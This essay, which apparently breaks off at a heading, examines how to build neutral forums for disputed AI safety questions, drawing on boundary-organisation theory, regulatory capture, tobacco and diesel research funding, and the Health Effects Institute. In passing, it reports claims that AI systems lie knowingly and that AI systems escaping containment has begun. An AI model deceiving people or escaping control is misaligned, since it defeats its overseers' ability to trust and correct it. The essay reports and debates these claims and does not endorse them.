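# Designing credible neutral forums for contested AI safety questions

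## What a neutral forum on AI risk has to achieve

A neutral forum brings opposed parties together, or gives them shared evidence, without belonging to any of them. Such forums have dealt with air pollution, climate change and large dams. Since 2016, companies, governments and researchers have tried to build them for artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about how dangerous the most capable systems are, which dangers deserve attention first, and whose tests of those systems to trust.

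The disagreement extends to the term "AI safety" itself. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, identifies at least four meanings: research to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, engineering to make products reliable, and the design of institutions to govern the leading developers. A forum with "AI safety" in its title has to choose among these meanings first, and each choice suits some parties better than others.

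### The parties

Frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of the evidence. They have the models before release, the training data, internal test results and records of what went wrong. They also sell the models, and outsiders see mainly what the companies decide to show. Wallsten, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2026, notes that policymakers know little about how companies identify and manage risks in practice.

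Governments could demand more, but they have their own strategic interests. President Trump has called AI dominance a national security imperative, President Xi has directed a "whole-of-nation" effort, and President Macron has described French investment in AI as a fight for sovereignty. An official who wants a national champion has some reason to welcome reassuring findings about domestic companies and alarming ones about foreign rivals.

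Critics outside companies and governments contest the accepted account of AI risk from opposite directions. Some think the world is neglecting a catastrophe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay from that camp, argues that superintelligent AI would change the world so much that nobody could overstate the urgency of governing it. Others think talk of catastrophe exaggerates what AI will do, or draws attention away from people AI already harms. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) discusses privacy, discrimination, copyright and the industry's hold over the rules that govern it. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that current priorities overlook the risks of addiction to AI products and the loss of human skills.

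People fit these camps only roughly. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, dismisses science-fiction scenarios as expressions of fear that point to no realistic policy. But in the same essay, Butterick also accepts that AI systems hacking their way out of containment is plausible and has begun to happen.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort positions on AI along two axes: how seriously people take its power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and slow organisations. They place many AI chief executives high on transformation and low on bottlenecks, because these executives expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. They place some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, and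 say these critics focus on slowing the growth of capabilities for that reason. People who score low on transformation and high on bottlenecks treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put themselves high on both axes. They expect rapid progress in capabilities, think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects, and want much more spent on making society resilient.

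They published the chart to announce their own research organisation, so it is partisan, but it still shows how a panel can be balanced on one question and one-sided on another. A committee drawn half from company leadership and half from people who fear extinction would look balanced, and it would be balanced on whether to slow down. But its members might all agree on how fast a very capable system could change the world outside the laboratory, and then the committee would include nobody who doubts them.

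### What they are arguing about

Some of the disputes concern plain facts. In May 2026, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questioned a claim by Google about what its agents had achieved and at what price. The post's subtitle was about the importance of independent evaluation. To settle a dispute like this, someone trusted by both the company and its doubters has to examine what the agents produced, how much human help they had and which costs the stated price left out.

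It is harder to settle how close AI has come to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Forecasts of explosive progress depend on it, but the two sides can accept the same test results and still disagree about which ones matter. Kapoor and colleagues object that most tests use tasks whose success a computer can easily verify, and they see a widening gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

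Some disputes are about interpretation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in a New York Times interview quoted by Prospect that people are catching AI systems in lies, and that the systems very probably knew their statements were false. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and with a course of its own. Both sides could read the same transcript without changing their minds. A forum might still get them to say in advance what behaviour would count as deception, a task better suited to a convener than to a laboratory.

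### Answering to both sides

The political scientist David Guston developed a theory of institutions that serve two parties and keep the trust of both. It starts from principal-agent theory, an economic account of delegation in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work. The principal may choose badly because it knows too little about the candidates (adverse selection), and the agent can shirk because the principal knows too little about the work (moral hazard). Governments face both problems when they fund science.

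In *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, Guston (1999) studied the technology transfer office at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Politicians wanted proof that research money produced something, and scientists wanted resources. The office helped researchers patent and market their discoveries, and Guston explained in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000) that the same patents served both groups. Evaluators counted them as evidence of economic return, while researchers drew laboratory funds and personal income from them. Sociologists call this a boundary object, meaning something two groups can use for different purposes without having to agree on what it is for.

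A boundary organisation works between science and politics and answers to both. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria. The organisation creates opportunities to make and use boundary objects. People from both sides take part in its work, along with professionals who often mediate. It also has a distinct line of accountability to each side. On Guston's theory, this dual accountability keeps the organisation stable, because it must satisfy two opposed authorities at once and so neither can pull it to its own side. This is surprising because the usual advice is to protect experts by isolating them.

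The workshop report illustrates this with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and read its work, so its staff negotiated partisan differences afresh for each study and produced reports that either party could use. The workshop also discussed the case of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly.

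The congressional office is the closer model for AI because its principals were political opponents. A well-made test result could serve as a boundary object in the same way, where a company cites it to customers, a regulator uses it to decide whether to act, and critics of either kind build their arguments on it. But Guston's theory has two sets of principals, and a forum on AI risk has at least four, some of whom have no organisation that could sign an agreement for them. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* makes the related complaint that scholars of international relations apply the concept to settings where the actors' real interactions do not fit it. The early evidence that boundary organisations help was also thin. The 1999 workshop was presented as a check on plausibility, with formal testing left for later. In *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (2010),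 Clark, Tomich and colleagues studied a network of agricultural research programmes and singled out three things as especially important: which stakeholders take part, how they govern the work, and whether they use boundary objects.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A correct finding can still have no effect. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains such failures in terms of salience, credibility and legitimacy, which it treats as users' judgements rather than properties of the research.

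Credibility is whether users believe the findings are technically sound. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part, which organisations supported the work, and whether interests or science seem to have settled the result. Salience is whether the findings bear on a decision when someone has to make it. Legitimacy is whether the parties think the process treated their interests and views fairly.

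Work fails if it falls below the threshold for any one of these qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had expert authors, but they pursued questions of little interest to its main audience, the countries in the biodiversity convention, which largely ignored it. The follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), therefore recommends raising all three together. This is difficult because a step that raises one often lowers another.

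Suppose a forum tests whether a new model could help someone attack computer networks, and invites the developer's own security engineers to help design the tests. The engineers know which results would affect next month's release, so their involvement increases the study's salience. It also reduces credibility, because a critic who learns that the developer helped design the tests will trust the results less. If the forum excludes the engineers, the critic will have more trust in the results, but the tests may miss what the model does best, or the results may arrive after the release. Including several kinds of critic in the design group would improve legitimacy, but could also prolong the study until no particular decision depended on it.

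Careful sequencing can ease the conflict. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first asked regional groups what they needed to know, then gave the analysis to a smaller group of experts. In southwest Nebraska, where farmers were draining an aquifer, the manager of the local water district and a county adviser spent years carrying questions and data between farmers, state officials and government hydrologists. Farmers and officials chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. The hydrologists kept control of the modelling and had it peer reviewed. Districts in Texas without such go-betweens were ready to regulate pumping by the late 1990s but had no model that could persuade their constituents.

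Cash and colleagues say they have found no formula for the balance. Their cases, which cover water, crops, fisheries and weather forecasts, are also easier than AI. The Nebraskan farmers would all suffer if the aquifer ran dry, so they wanted an accurate model even if they disliked some of the rules that might follow. A company about to release a product may benefit from an inaccurate answer.

### Capture and its routes

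Capture means steering a body towards the interests of those it studies or oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture more strictly, as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. They say that proving it requires an account of the public interest that others could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

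Few accusations of capture meet that standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and that most real cases are weak, meaning the public is still better off with the regulation than without it.

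Their standard suits a scholar deciding whether capture has occurred. A forum has a harder problem, because parties who judge it by proxy will leave over capture that nobody has proved. Its designers therefore have to close, or at least expose, the routes by which capture could happen. This is a large task in AI because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, capture is easier where technology changes fast, industry knows more than its regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

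Money is the most familiar route. A sponsor can shape research without asking for a particular result, by choosing which people and topics to support. Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies in other industries have found a funding effect, a tendency for the work to favour whoever paid for it. In AI, Birhane and colleagues describe company-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes, and dual posts that let academics draw an industry salary while publishing under a university's name. They also coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms of capture on their list. That figure measures what journalists report, and the researchers say they did not try to estimate how much capture there is.

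Appointments can also weaken trust in a forum's neutrality, though more slowly. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Such a move proves nothing about earlier decisions, but it gives opponents a reason to re-examine them, and officials still in office can see what they might earn later.

A company that alone decides who may examine its systems can easily admit friendly examiners, turn others away, and publish only the internal studies that came out well. This advantage shows up less in the open parts of policymaking than one might expect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, looking for signs of "information capture", in which companies swamp officials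 with technical material. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. However, the study covers only the evidence that commenters cite, so it leaves out whatever companies keep in their own files.

The last route is a shared outlook, which Olney was counting on. People who train together, attend the same conferences and admire the same colleagues come to find the same questions natural. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Seven mentioned the industry's status, ten its influence over academics, and fifteen its power to set the agenda. These are impressions from a small sample, but industry could set a forum's agenda even if the forum's finances and hiring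 were beyond reproach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture does not have to be corrupt, and adds that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies also have reasons to lean on a regulator, because AI may threaten their livelihoods. Critics of the industry can capture a forum too, since one staffed entirely from a single school of risk research would also have a shared outlook.

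### Whether any body can be neutral

Sociologists of science have a more basic objection. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, summarises three decades of their work as showing that no essential feature separates science from other activities, and that people draw the line according to circumstances and strategy, which is known as boundary work. If that is right, no institution can stand outside politics. For example, choosing to measure whether a model can break into a network, and leaving its effect on wages for another year, is already a political choice.

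The objection is sound, and it defeats any forum that asks to be trusted because its staff have no views. It does much less damage to one that asks to be trusted because of its procedures. According to research that Guston and colleagues describe, negotiators on the ozone layer presumed that politics tainted any science from another country, and institutions developed to vouch for the findings anyway. Someone who assumes that everybody is biased can still accept a result if they helped choose the question, saw the data and had the right to publish a dissent. The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment had opinions, but the two parties relied on an arrangement under which those opinions could not easily decide a report.

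No procedure will satisfy a party that benefits from doubt. Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment's implications will play up its uncertainties to attack its credibility. The most a forum can do is agree on the rules with such a party beforehand, so that others can see if it objects to them only after learning the result.

### Six questions for a designer

Six questions about any proposed forum bring these dangers down to particular clauses in its charter.

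The number of sponsors affects a forum's credibility, as does whether their interests conflict, but much depends on whether a sponsor can stop paying after an unwelcome report. Wallsten would prevent this with an irrevocable endowment.

A forum's credibility depends partly on who appoints the people in charge and whether the appointers can also remove them. A board that every party has accepted gives the forum credibility before it publishes anything, while a forum whose board was picked by one party has to earn credibility through its reports.

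Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from science policy between the issue advocate, who uses evidence to narrow the choice towards a favoured policy, and the honest broker, who uses it to widen the range of options. A forum can inadvertently act as an issue advocate if the people who set its agenda all worry about the same thing.

The question of who controls the evidence may be the hardest of the six for AI, because the companies under study own the models and test records. A forum that needs permission to see them has to consider what it would do, and what it would tell the public, if the companies withdrew that permission.

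The parties need to know who decides what is published and whether a minority can print its disagreement alongside the main findings. A sponsor's right to review a draft for trade secrets can turn into a right to delay it, and delay is often enough to make the findings irrelevant to decision-makers.

A forum can lose a party's support when companies withdraw access, critics resign in public, or governments shut it down. By Wallsten's account, the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it. Satisfying every party doesn't guarantee that a forum will survive. The Office of Technology Assessment had a reputation for neutrality among both Democrats and Republicans, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that Congress was serious about cutting spending.

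## Research institutes paid for by industry alone: tobacco and diesel

By the end of 1953 researchers had tied smoking to the steep rise in lung cancer, and demand for American cigarettes was falling. In January 1954 the manufacturers bought a full page in more than 400 newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", promising to cooperate closely with those who safeguard public health. That year they also founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, which used only industry money to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. The strategy came from John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

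### A respected board and a second channel

A Scientific Advisory Board of well-regarded researchers reviewed grant applications to the Council, which did award grants. By 1986 the Council was advertising more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 published papers. By 1991 it was spending $18 million a year, according to Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes*.

*When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* retells a joke that Gordon Sato, a cell biologist on the board, used to defend the arrangement. A dean scolds the obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis for taking money from a condom manufacturer. Semmelweis tells him not to worry, because he has a machine in his basement that takes in dirty money at the top and lets it out clean at the bottom. Sato thought the source of research money didn't matter, only its use.

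This holds up fairly well as a defence of the individual scientist. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards of cigarette smoking* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed the Council's grantees and found that, despite their funding, 93% of those who answered strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. The industry still called the question open, and told Time that it sponsored studies without regard to results.

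The board also did not see every project the Council funded. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero draws on internal documents released through lawsuits and by whistleblowers to describe a second funding channel, called "special projects". From 1966, the industry's lawyers made many of the Council's funding decisions. The Council awarded at least $14.6 million to special projects between 1972 and 1991, and lawyers chose the studies, helped to design them and helped to spread the results. In an earlier paper, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), Bero and four colleagues concluded from documents of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson and its parent that scientific merit had played little role in selecting outside projects.

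Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote in a 1978 memo to the company's chairman that the Council had begun as public relations, but that its research had also met a legal responsibility. He added that some now wanted it to supply quick replies to anti-smoking groups. The industry used the special projects to find scientists and doctors who might testify for it in court or before legislators.

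### Honest answers to chosen questions

The special projects took a fairly small part of the Council's money. Most of the rest paid for sound work by people who thought cigarettes were deadly, but that work could still have helped the industry because of the topics it covered. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco funding with technology funding, notes that most of the Council's grants went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Where funders could not blame cancer on something else, they preferred research on the basic science of the disease to studies of what smoking did.

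Suppose a sponsor pays for a hundred studies of lung cancer, and ninety of them examine viruses, inherited risk, diet and stress. Even if every study is competent and every result correct, a legislator who looks them over will think that scientists are still searching for the cause, and the sponsor can truthfully say it has paid for a great deal of research into the disease. The Council for Tobacco Research funded studies of genetic factors in lung disease, low-protein diets, and whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had taken the Council's grants.

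The clearest figures come from a sister body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies set up in 1988, after the argument had moved to second-hand smoke. It too funded research through two channels. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists, and 70% of those projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million to projects approved by its board of tobacco executives, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke. Most of these measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its health effects, which suited the industry's claim that exposure was too low to matter. Six of the Center's investigators testified at government hearings, all on the industry's side.

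Sometimes the industry went beyond choosing questions. One study paid for by the Center concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found that its data had been altered and fabricated. In another case, three companies financed a study of Japanese couples to discredit an influential paper that linked husbands' smoking to lung cancer in their wives. A law firm managed the project. The published article listed an industry consultant as its sole author and acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but it left out the lawyers, so readers could not tell who had done the work. Years later, one of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, showed that the full set did not support the article's conclusion.

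The advisory board could have said publicly what its members believed. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, asked all 13 members whether smoking causes lung cancer. Only four replied, despite repeated requests, and all four said yes. Two more had said so in their publications. A similar board in Australia had publicly rejected its industry's position. The American board influenced which grants were made, but neither its charter nor its usual practice gave it a role in addressing the question the public thought it existed to answer, and its silence helped the companies.

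### Closure by lawsuit

Litigation by American states exposed this, which none of the Council's own procedures had done. The litigation ended in the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 and released millions of internal documents. Under the text published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), the Council and the Center had to dissolve, and the manufacturers may not reconstitute the Council "or its function in any form". The settlement also set rules for any new trade association the companies control. The association's officers cannot work for a member company, its lawyers cannot also act for one, and it must keep minutes of board meetings for at least five years. For the association's first seven years, state antitrust authorities can inspect its records if they have reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

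Another clause forbids manufacturers from agreeing with each other to suppress research into smoking and health. But it doesn't require them to do any research, and it does little to stop a company from suppressing research on its own. In 2000 Philip Morris started an External Research Program structured much like the Center, and three of its six scientific advisers had previous ties to the Center. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* lists other successors, including an Institute for Science and Health financed by British American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that they had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents".

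### The carmakers' institute

The German car industry's research group ran into trouble similar to the Council's, although the industry sells something most people want. This suggests that the Council's history may not be due only to the unusual wickedness of the tobacco companies, which knew that their product killed people.

BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and the parts maker Bosch founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (EUGT, from its German name) in Berlin in 2007. Volkswagen called it an independent research institute with its members as equal partners, in a statement reproduced in The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing*. All its money came from the industry, and no regulator was among its founders. In the United States, by contrast, carmakers had by then shared the cost of such research with the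 regulator for a quarter of a century.

In 2014 it commissioned the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in Albuquerque to show that the latest diesels were much cleaner than older ones. Ten long-tailed macaques sat in airtight chambers and breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen Beetle. The comparison vehicle was a 1999 Ford diesel pickup, according to BioEdge's *Germany outraged by emissions tests on animals and humans*. The Beetle carried the software Volkswagen was using to cheat on emissions tests. The software cut pollution when the car was on a test bench and let it rise on the road. Fortune (2018) puts the Beetle's emissions at 40 times the legal limit. The New York Times, which broke the story, reported that the institute's scientists did not know about the software.

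Even with a flawless method, the result would have been worthless as evidence about cars in traffic, because the sponsor had supplied the test car. An AI developer that picks which version of a model goes to an outside tester could likewise supply one that differs from the version the public uses.

The results were never published. Volkswagen says the study was never completed and that final results were not yet available when the members dissolved EUGT on 30 June 2017. This may be true, but because the sponsors could close the institute, they could also end an awkward project without having to refuse permission to publish it.

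When the story broke in January 2018, most of the anger was about the monkey tests, and then about a separate experiment on people. EUGT had paid for a study carried out in 2013 at Aachen University Hospital, in which 25 healthy volunteers inhaled nitrogen dioxide, a component of diesel exhaust, for three hours. A German minister called such tests "abominable", according to the BBC's *German shock at car exhaust tests on humans and monkeys*. Thomas Kraus, a professor at the hospital, said in DW's *German clinic defends auto firms' NO2 test ethics* (2018) that EUGT had not interfered in the research in any way and that none of the volunteers had suffered ill effects. BMW said it had no influence on the design or methods of the group's studies.

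Kraus may well be right on both points, and the outrage was partly misplaced, since toxicologists often expose volunteers to low doses of common pollutants. But the defence doesn't address the choice of study. Having twenty-five healthy young people breathe one gas for an afternoon can show whether a short exposure irritates healthy lungs, but not what years of traffic fumes do to children, the old or people with asthma. Mother Jones' *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018) cites a European Parliament committee's figure of 72,000 premature deaths from nitrogen dioxide in Europe in a single year, and the argument over diesel was about such deaths. A sponsor that wants reassuring results can get them honestly by funding studies of short exposure in healthy people and leaving studies of long-term exposure in vulnerable people to others.

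The food industry tried the obvious remedy of putting outsiders on the board. A Coca-Cola executive founded the International Life Sciences Institute in 1978. Food companies were among its main funders, but its rules reserved at least half its board seats for academics and other scientists from public institutions, and its Chinese branch worked from inside the government's disease control agency. In the medical journal BMJ in 2019, the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced how the branch helped to shift Chinese obesity policy from diet towards exercise, which was the emphasis Coca-Cola favoured. Her interviews and documents cannot rule out that officials would have preferred exercise campaigns anyway. Still, companies paid for the programme, and the professors and officials who held seats and titles in it made its advice more persuasive to the government.

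### Measuring the funding effect

Anecdotes about bad sponsors can't show how strongly sponsorship and findings are associated in general. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Reviews were a good choice because their authors all had much the same evidence available. Barnes and Bero recorded each review's conclusion, quality, topic and year, whether it was peer reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

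Thirty-nine of the reviews, or 37%, concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Authors with industry ties had written 29 of those 39. The split looks starker from the other side:

| Authors | Harmless | Harmful | Share concluding "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without industry ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Studies of this kind usually report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another. The odds are the number of times the event happens divided by the number of times it does not, and a ratio of 1 means no association. For authors with industry ties, the odds of concluding "harmless" were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For the others they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. The odds ratio was therefore about 94, or 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the other characteristics.

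People often misread this number. Bero's later chapter describes the result as "about 90 times more likely", but that figure is a ratio of odds. The probabilities are 94% and 13%, a roughly sevenfold difference, which is still very large. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is rare, but much larger when it is common. None of the other characteristics, including quality, was associated with the conclusion.

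The association alone does not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry sought out scientists who already doubted the evidence. Some of the 29 reviews may record sincere opinions formed before the funding. Barnes and Bero could adjust for an article's quality but not for its author's prior views. The same problem arises with medicines. A company that drops its weak drugs early and pays for large trials only of the promising ones will report more successes than a university does, even if everyone is honest. Separating the effect of funding from the effect of selection would require assigning sponsors to scientists at random.

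For drugs and medical devices, the most thorough evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues published the latest version in 2017. It pooled 75 papers that had compared sponsored with unsponsored studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The estimate for harms was too uncertain to support a conclusion because it rested on four papers.

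This effect is much smaller than the one in tobacco, perhaps because a clinical trial leaves less room for judgement than a literature review does. But it was hard to detect by inspecting any single study. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) notes that sponsors can shape an outcome through how questions are framed and studies are designed. A company can, for instance, test its new drug against too low a dose of a rival and still run the trial flawlessly.

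Bero called the review "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. The review's own grades are more modest, with moderate quality for the finding on efficacy and low quality for the one on conclusions. Tobacco companies could also point out that Bero's work on passive smoking received money from the American Cancer Society and a Californian tobacco research programme, which Bero discloses. That funding is fair to question, though neither funder sells a product whose sales depend on the findings.

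A sponsor can shift the published record without corrupting anyone, by finding one sincere sceptic and paying for ten more papers. Neither peer review of each paper nor a declaration of interests will reveal the shift. For the design of a forum, it therefore matters less than one might expect whether funding changes researchers' views or goes to researchers who already hold the views the sponsor wants.

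### From tobacco to technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies, like cigarette makers, increased their academic funding when public opinion turned against them and they faced the threat of regulation. They identify four purposes of tobacco companies' research funding: to look responsible, influence universities, steer scientists' questions and find receptive academics. They then look for parallels to each in AI. Their examples include Google's leaked instructions to its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016.

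They also used public CVs to record whether tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had taken grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 58% (19 of 33) had taken money from at least one of the companies. The figure rose to 97% (32 of 33) when they included graduate funding and past employment.

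Those percentages leave out everyone whose CV was uninformative. There were 49 ethics researchers in all, so the true share with direct funding is between 39% and 71%, and the share with any financial tie is between 65% and 98%. In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI faculty with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58%, so the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists.

The strongest objection is that the study has no equivalent of the Barnes and Bero result. Abdalla and Abdalla show who took industry money, but they do not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, and the analogy with tobacco encourages readers to assume that the conclusions differed. They acknowledge that they cannot prove any intention to manipulate, because no lawsuit has opened the companies' files. They also say that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it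 provokes, after early readers had dismissed the problem. They grant that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of an algorithm are harder to demonstrate than those of a cigarette.

A funding effect is harder to measure in AI than in tobacco research because the answer an AI company wants depends on the question, while everyone knew which answer a tobacco company wanted. An AI company gains from a finding that its new model is safe to release, but some critics suspect that it also gains from warnings about superintelligence, because these make its product sound powerful and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In a study of funded research on "AI risk" in general, it would therefore be hard to tell which conclusions favoured the sponsor. On narrower questions, such as whether a particular model passed a particular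 test, the sponsor's interest is clear enough for researchers to repeat the Barnes and Bero design.

Public health eventually dealt with tobacco by shutting the industry out. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires governments to protect health policy from the companies' interests. Abdalla and Abdalla would like something similar for researchers who study the social effects of AI, who would be financially independent and perhaps work outside computer science departments. But epidemiologists could link smoking to cancer from death records and interviews, without a cigarette company's help, while Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on AI is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets. They want the law to compel access. They also ask universities whether industry money should go only to national funding bodies or whole departments,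 so that no company chooses the researcher.

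## The Health Effects Institute: research funded jointly by regulator and industry

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require carmakers to test whether their vehicles' emissions harmed people's health. The companies were already on bad terms with the regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each side used research mainly to defend itself against the other. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science" and says it did not advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided that there must be a better way, and in 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research organisation that both sides would pay for but not run. Daniel Greenbaum later became its president.

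The institute's first chair was Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. As special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, Cox had demanded President Nixon's tapes, and Nixon had ordered his dismissal, so neither a government agency nor a car company could expect him to give in to pressure. Cox later proposed the institute as a model for cooperation between government and the organisations it affects. The institute was one of five case studies at the 1999 workshop on boundary organisations.

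The arrangement made sense for both funders. The companies had to produce health research anyway, and studies that the EPA disbelieved would have done little to protect them. The EPA got two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

### How the institute separates its sponsors from its results

The sponsors have most of their influence at the start. The EPA administrator and the core industry sponsors must both approve board members, so either side can block a candidate it considers hostile. When the Health Effects Institute announced two new directors in August 2020, it noted that the sponsors had approved them first. Sponsors also comment on the research plan, which the institute rewrites every five years. For the 2020 plan, it also consulted scientists, environmental groups, and state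 and international agencies.

After that, the sponsors have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies, and the board does not consult them when it appoints the scientific committees. A Research Committee turns the plan into calls for proposals. According to the record of the EPA's current grant in HigherGov, a database of US government awards, outside experts score the applications, the committee reviews them again and picks the winners, and the board gives final approval after reviewing the whole process. The institute expects to issue one call a year and fund four to eight studies from each.

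When a study ends, a separate Review Committee examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. People who have chosen a study and overseen it for three years want it to succeed, and the reviewers don't have that stake. The institute publishes the commentary with the report, so anyone who quotes a finding is quoting a document that also describes the study's weaknesses.

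The institute publishes every result, whether or not it finds harm. Its investigators may also publish in journals, but they must submit a final report covering all the analyses they ran. This stops a scientist from trying twenty statistical models and writing up only the most striking one. It also prevents what happened with EUGT's diesel study, when the sponsors dissolved the organisation and no results appeared. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, three of EUGT's founders, also sponsor the Health Effects Institute through their North American companies, which suggests that the structure mattered more than who paid.

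Finally, the institute does not take positions on policy. Its board feared that if the institute ever recommended a rule, people would read any later finding as a defence of that recommendation.

In a 1986 review, the GAO found that officials at the EPA and in the industry both considered the institute's work credible and objective. The EPA was less sure that the work was useful, and rated "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current regulatory questions. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the institute had credibility with both sides but too little salience. The GAO suggested more open dialogue between the institute and the EPA, which would make the research more relevant but also bring a sponsor closer to it.

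### Opening the Six Cities data

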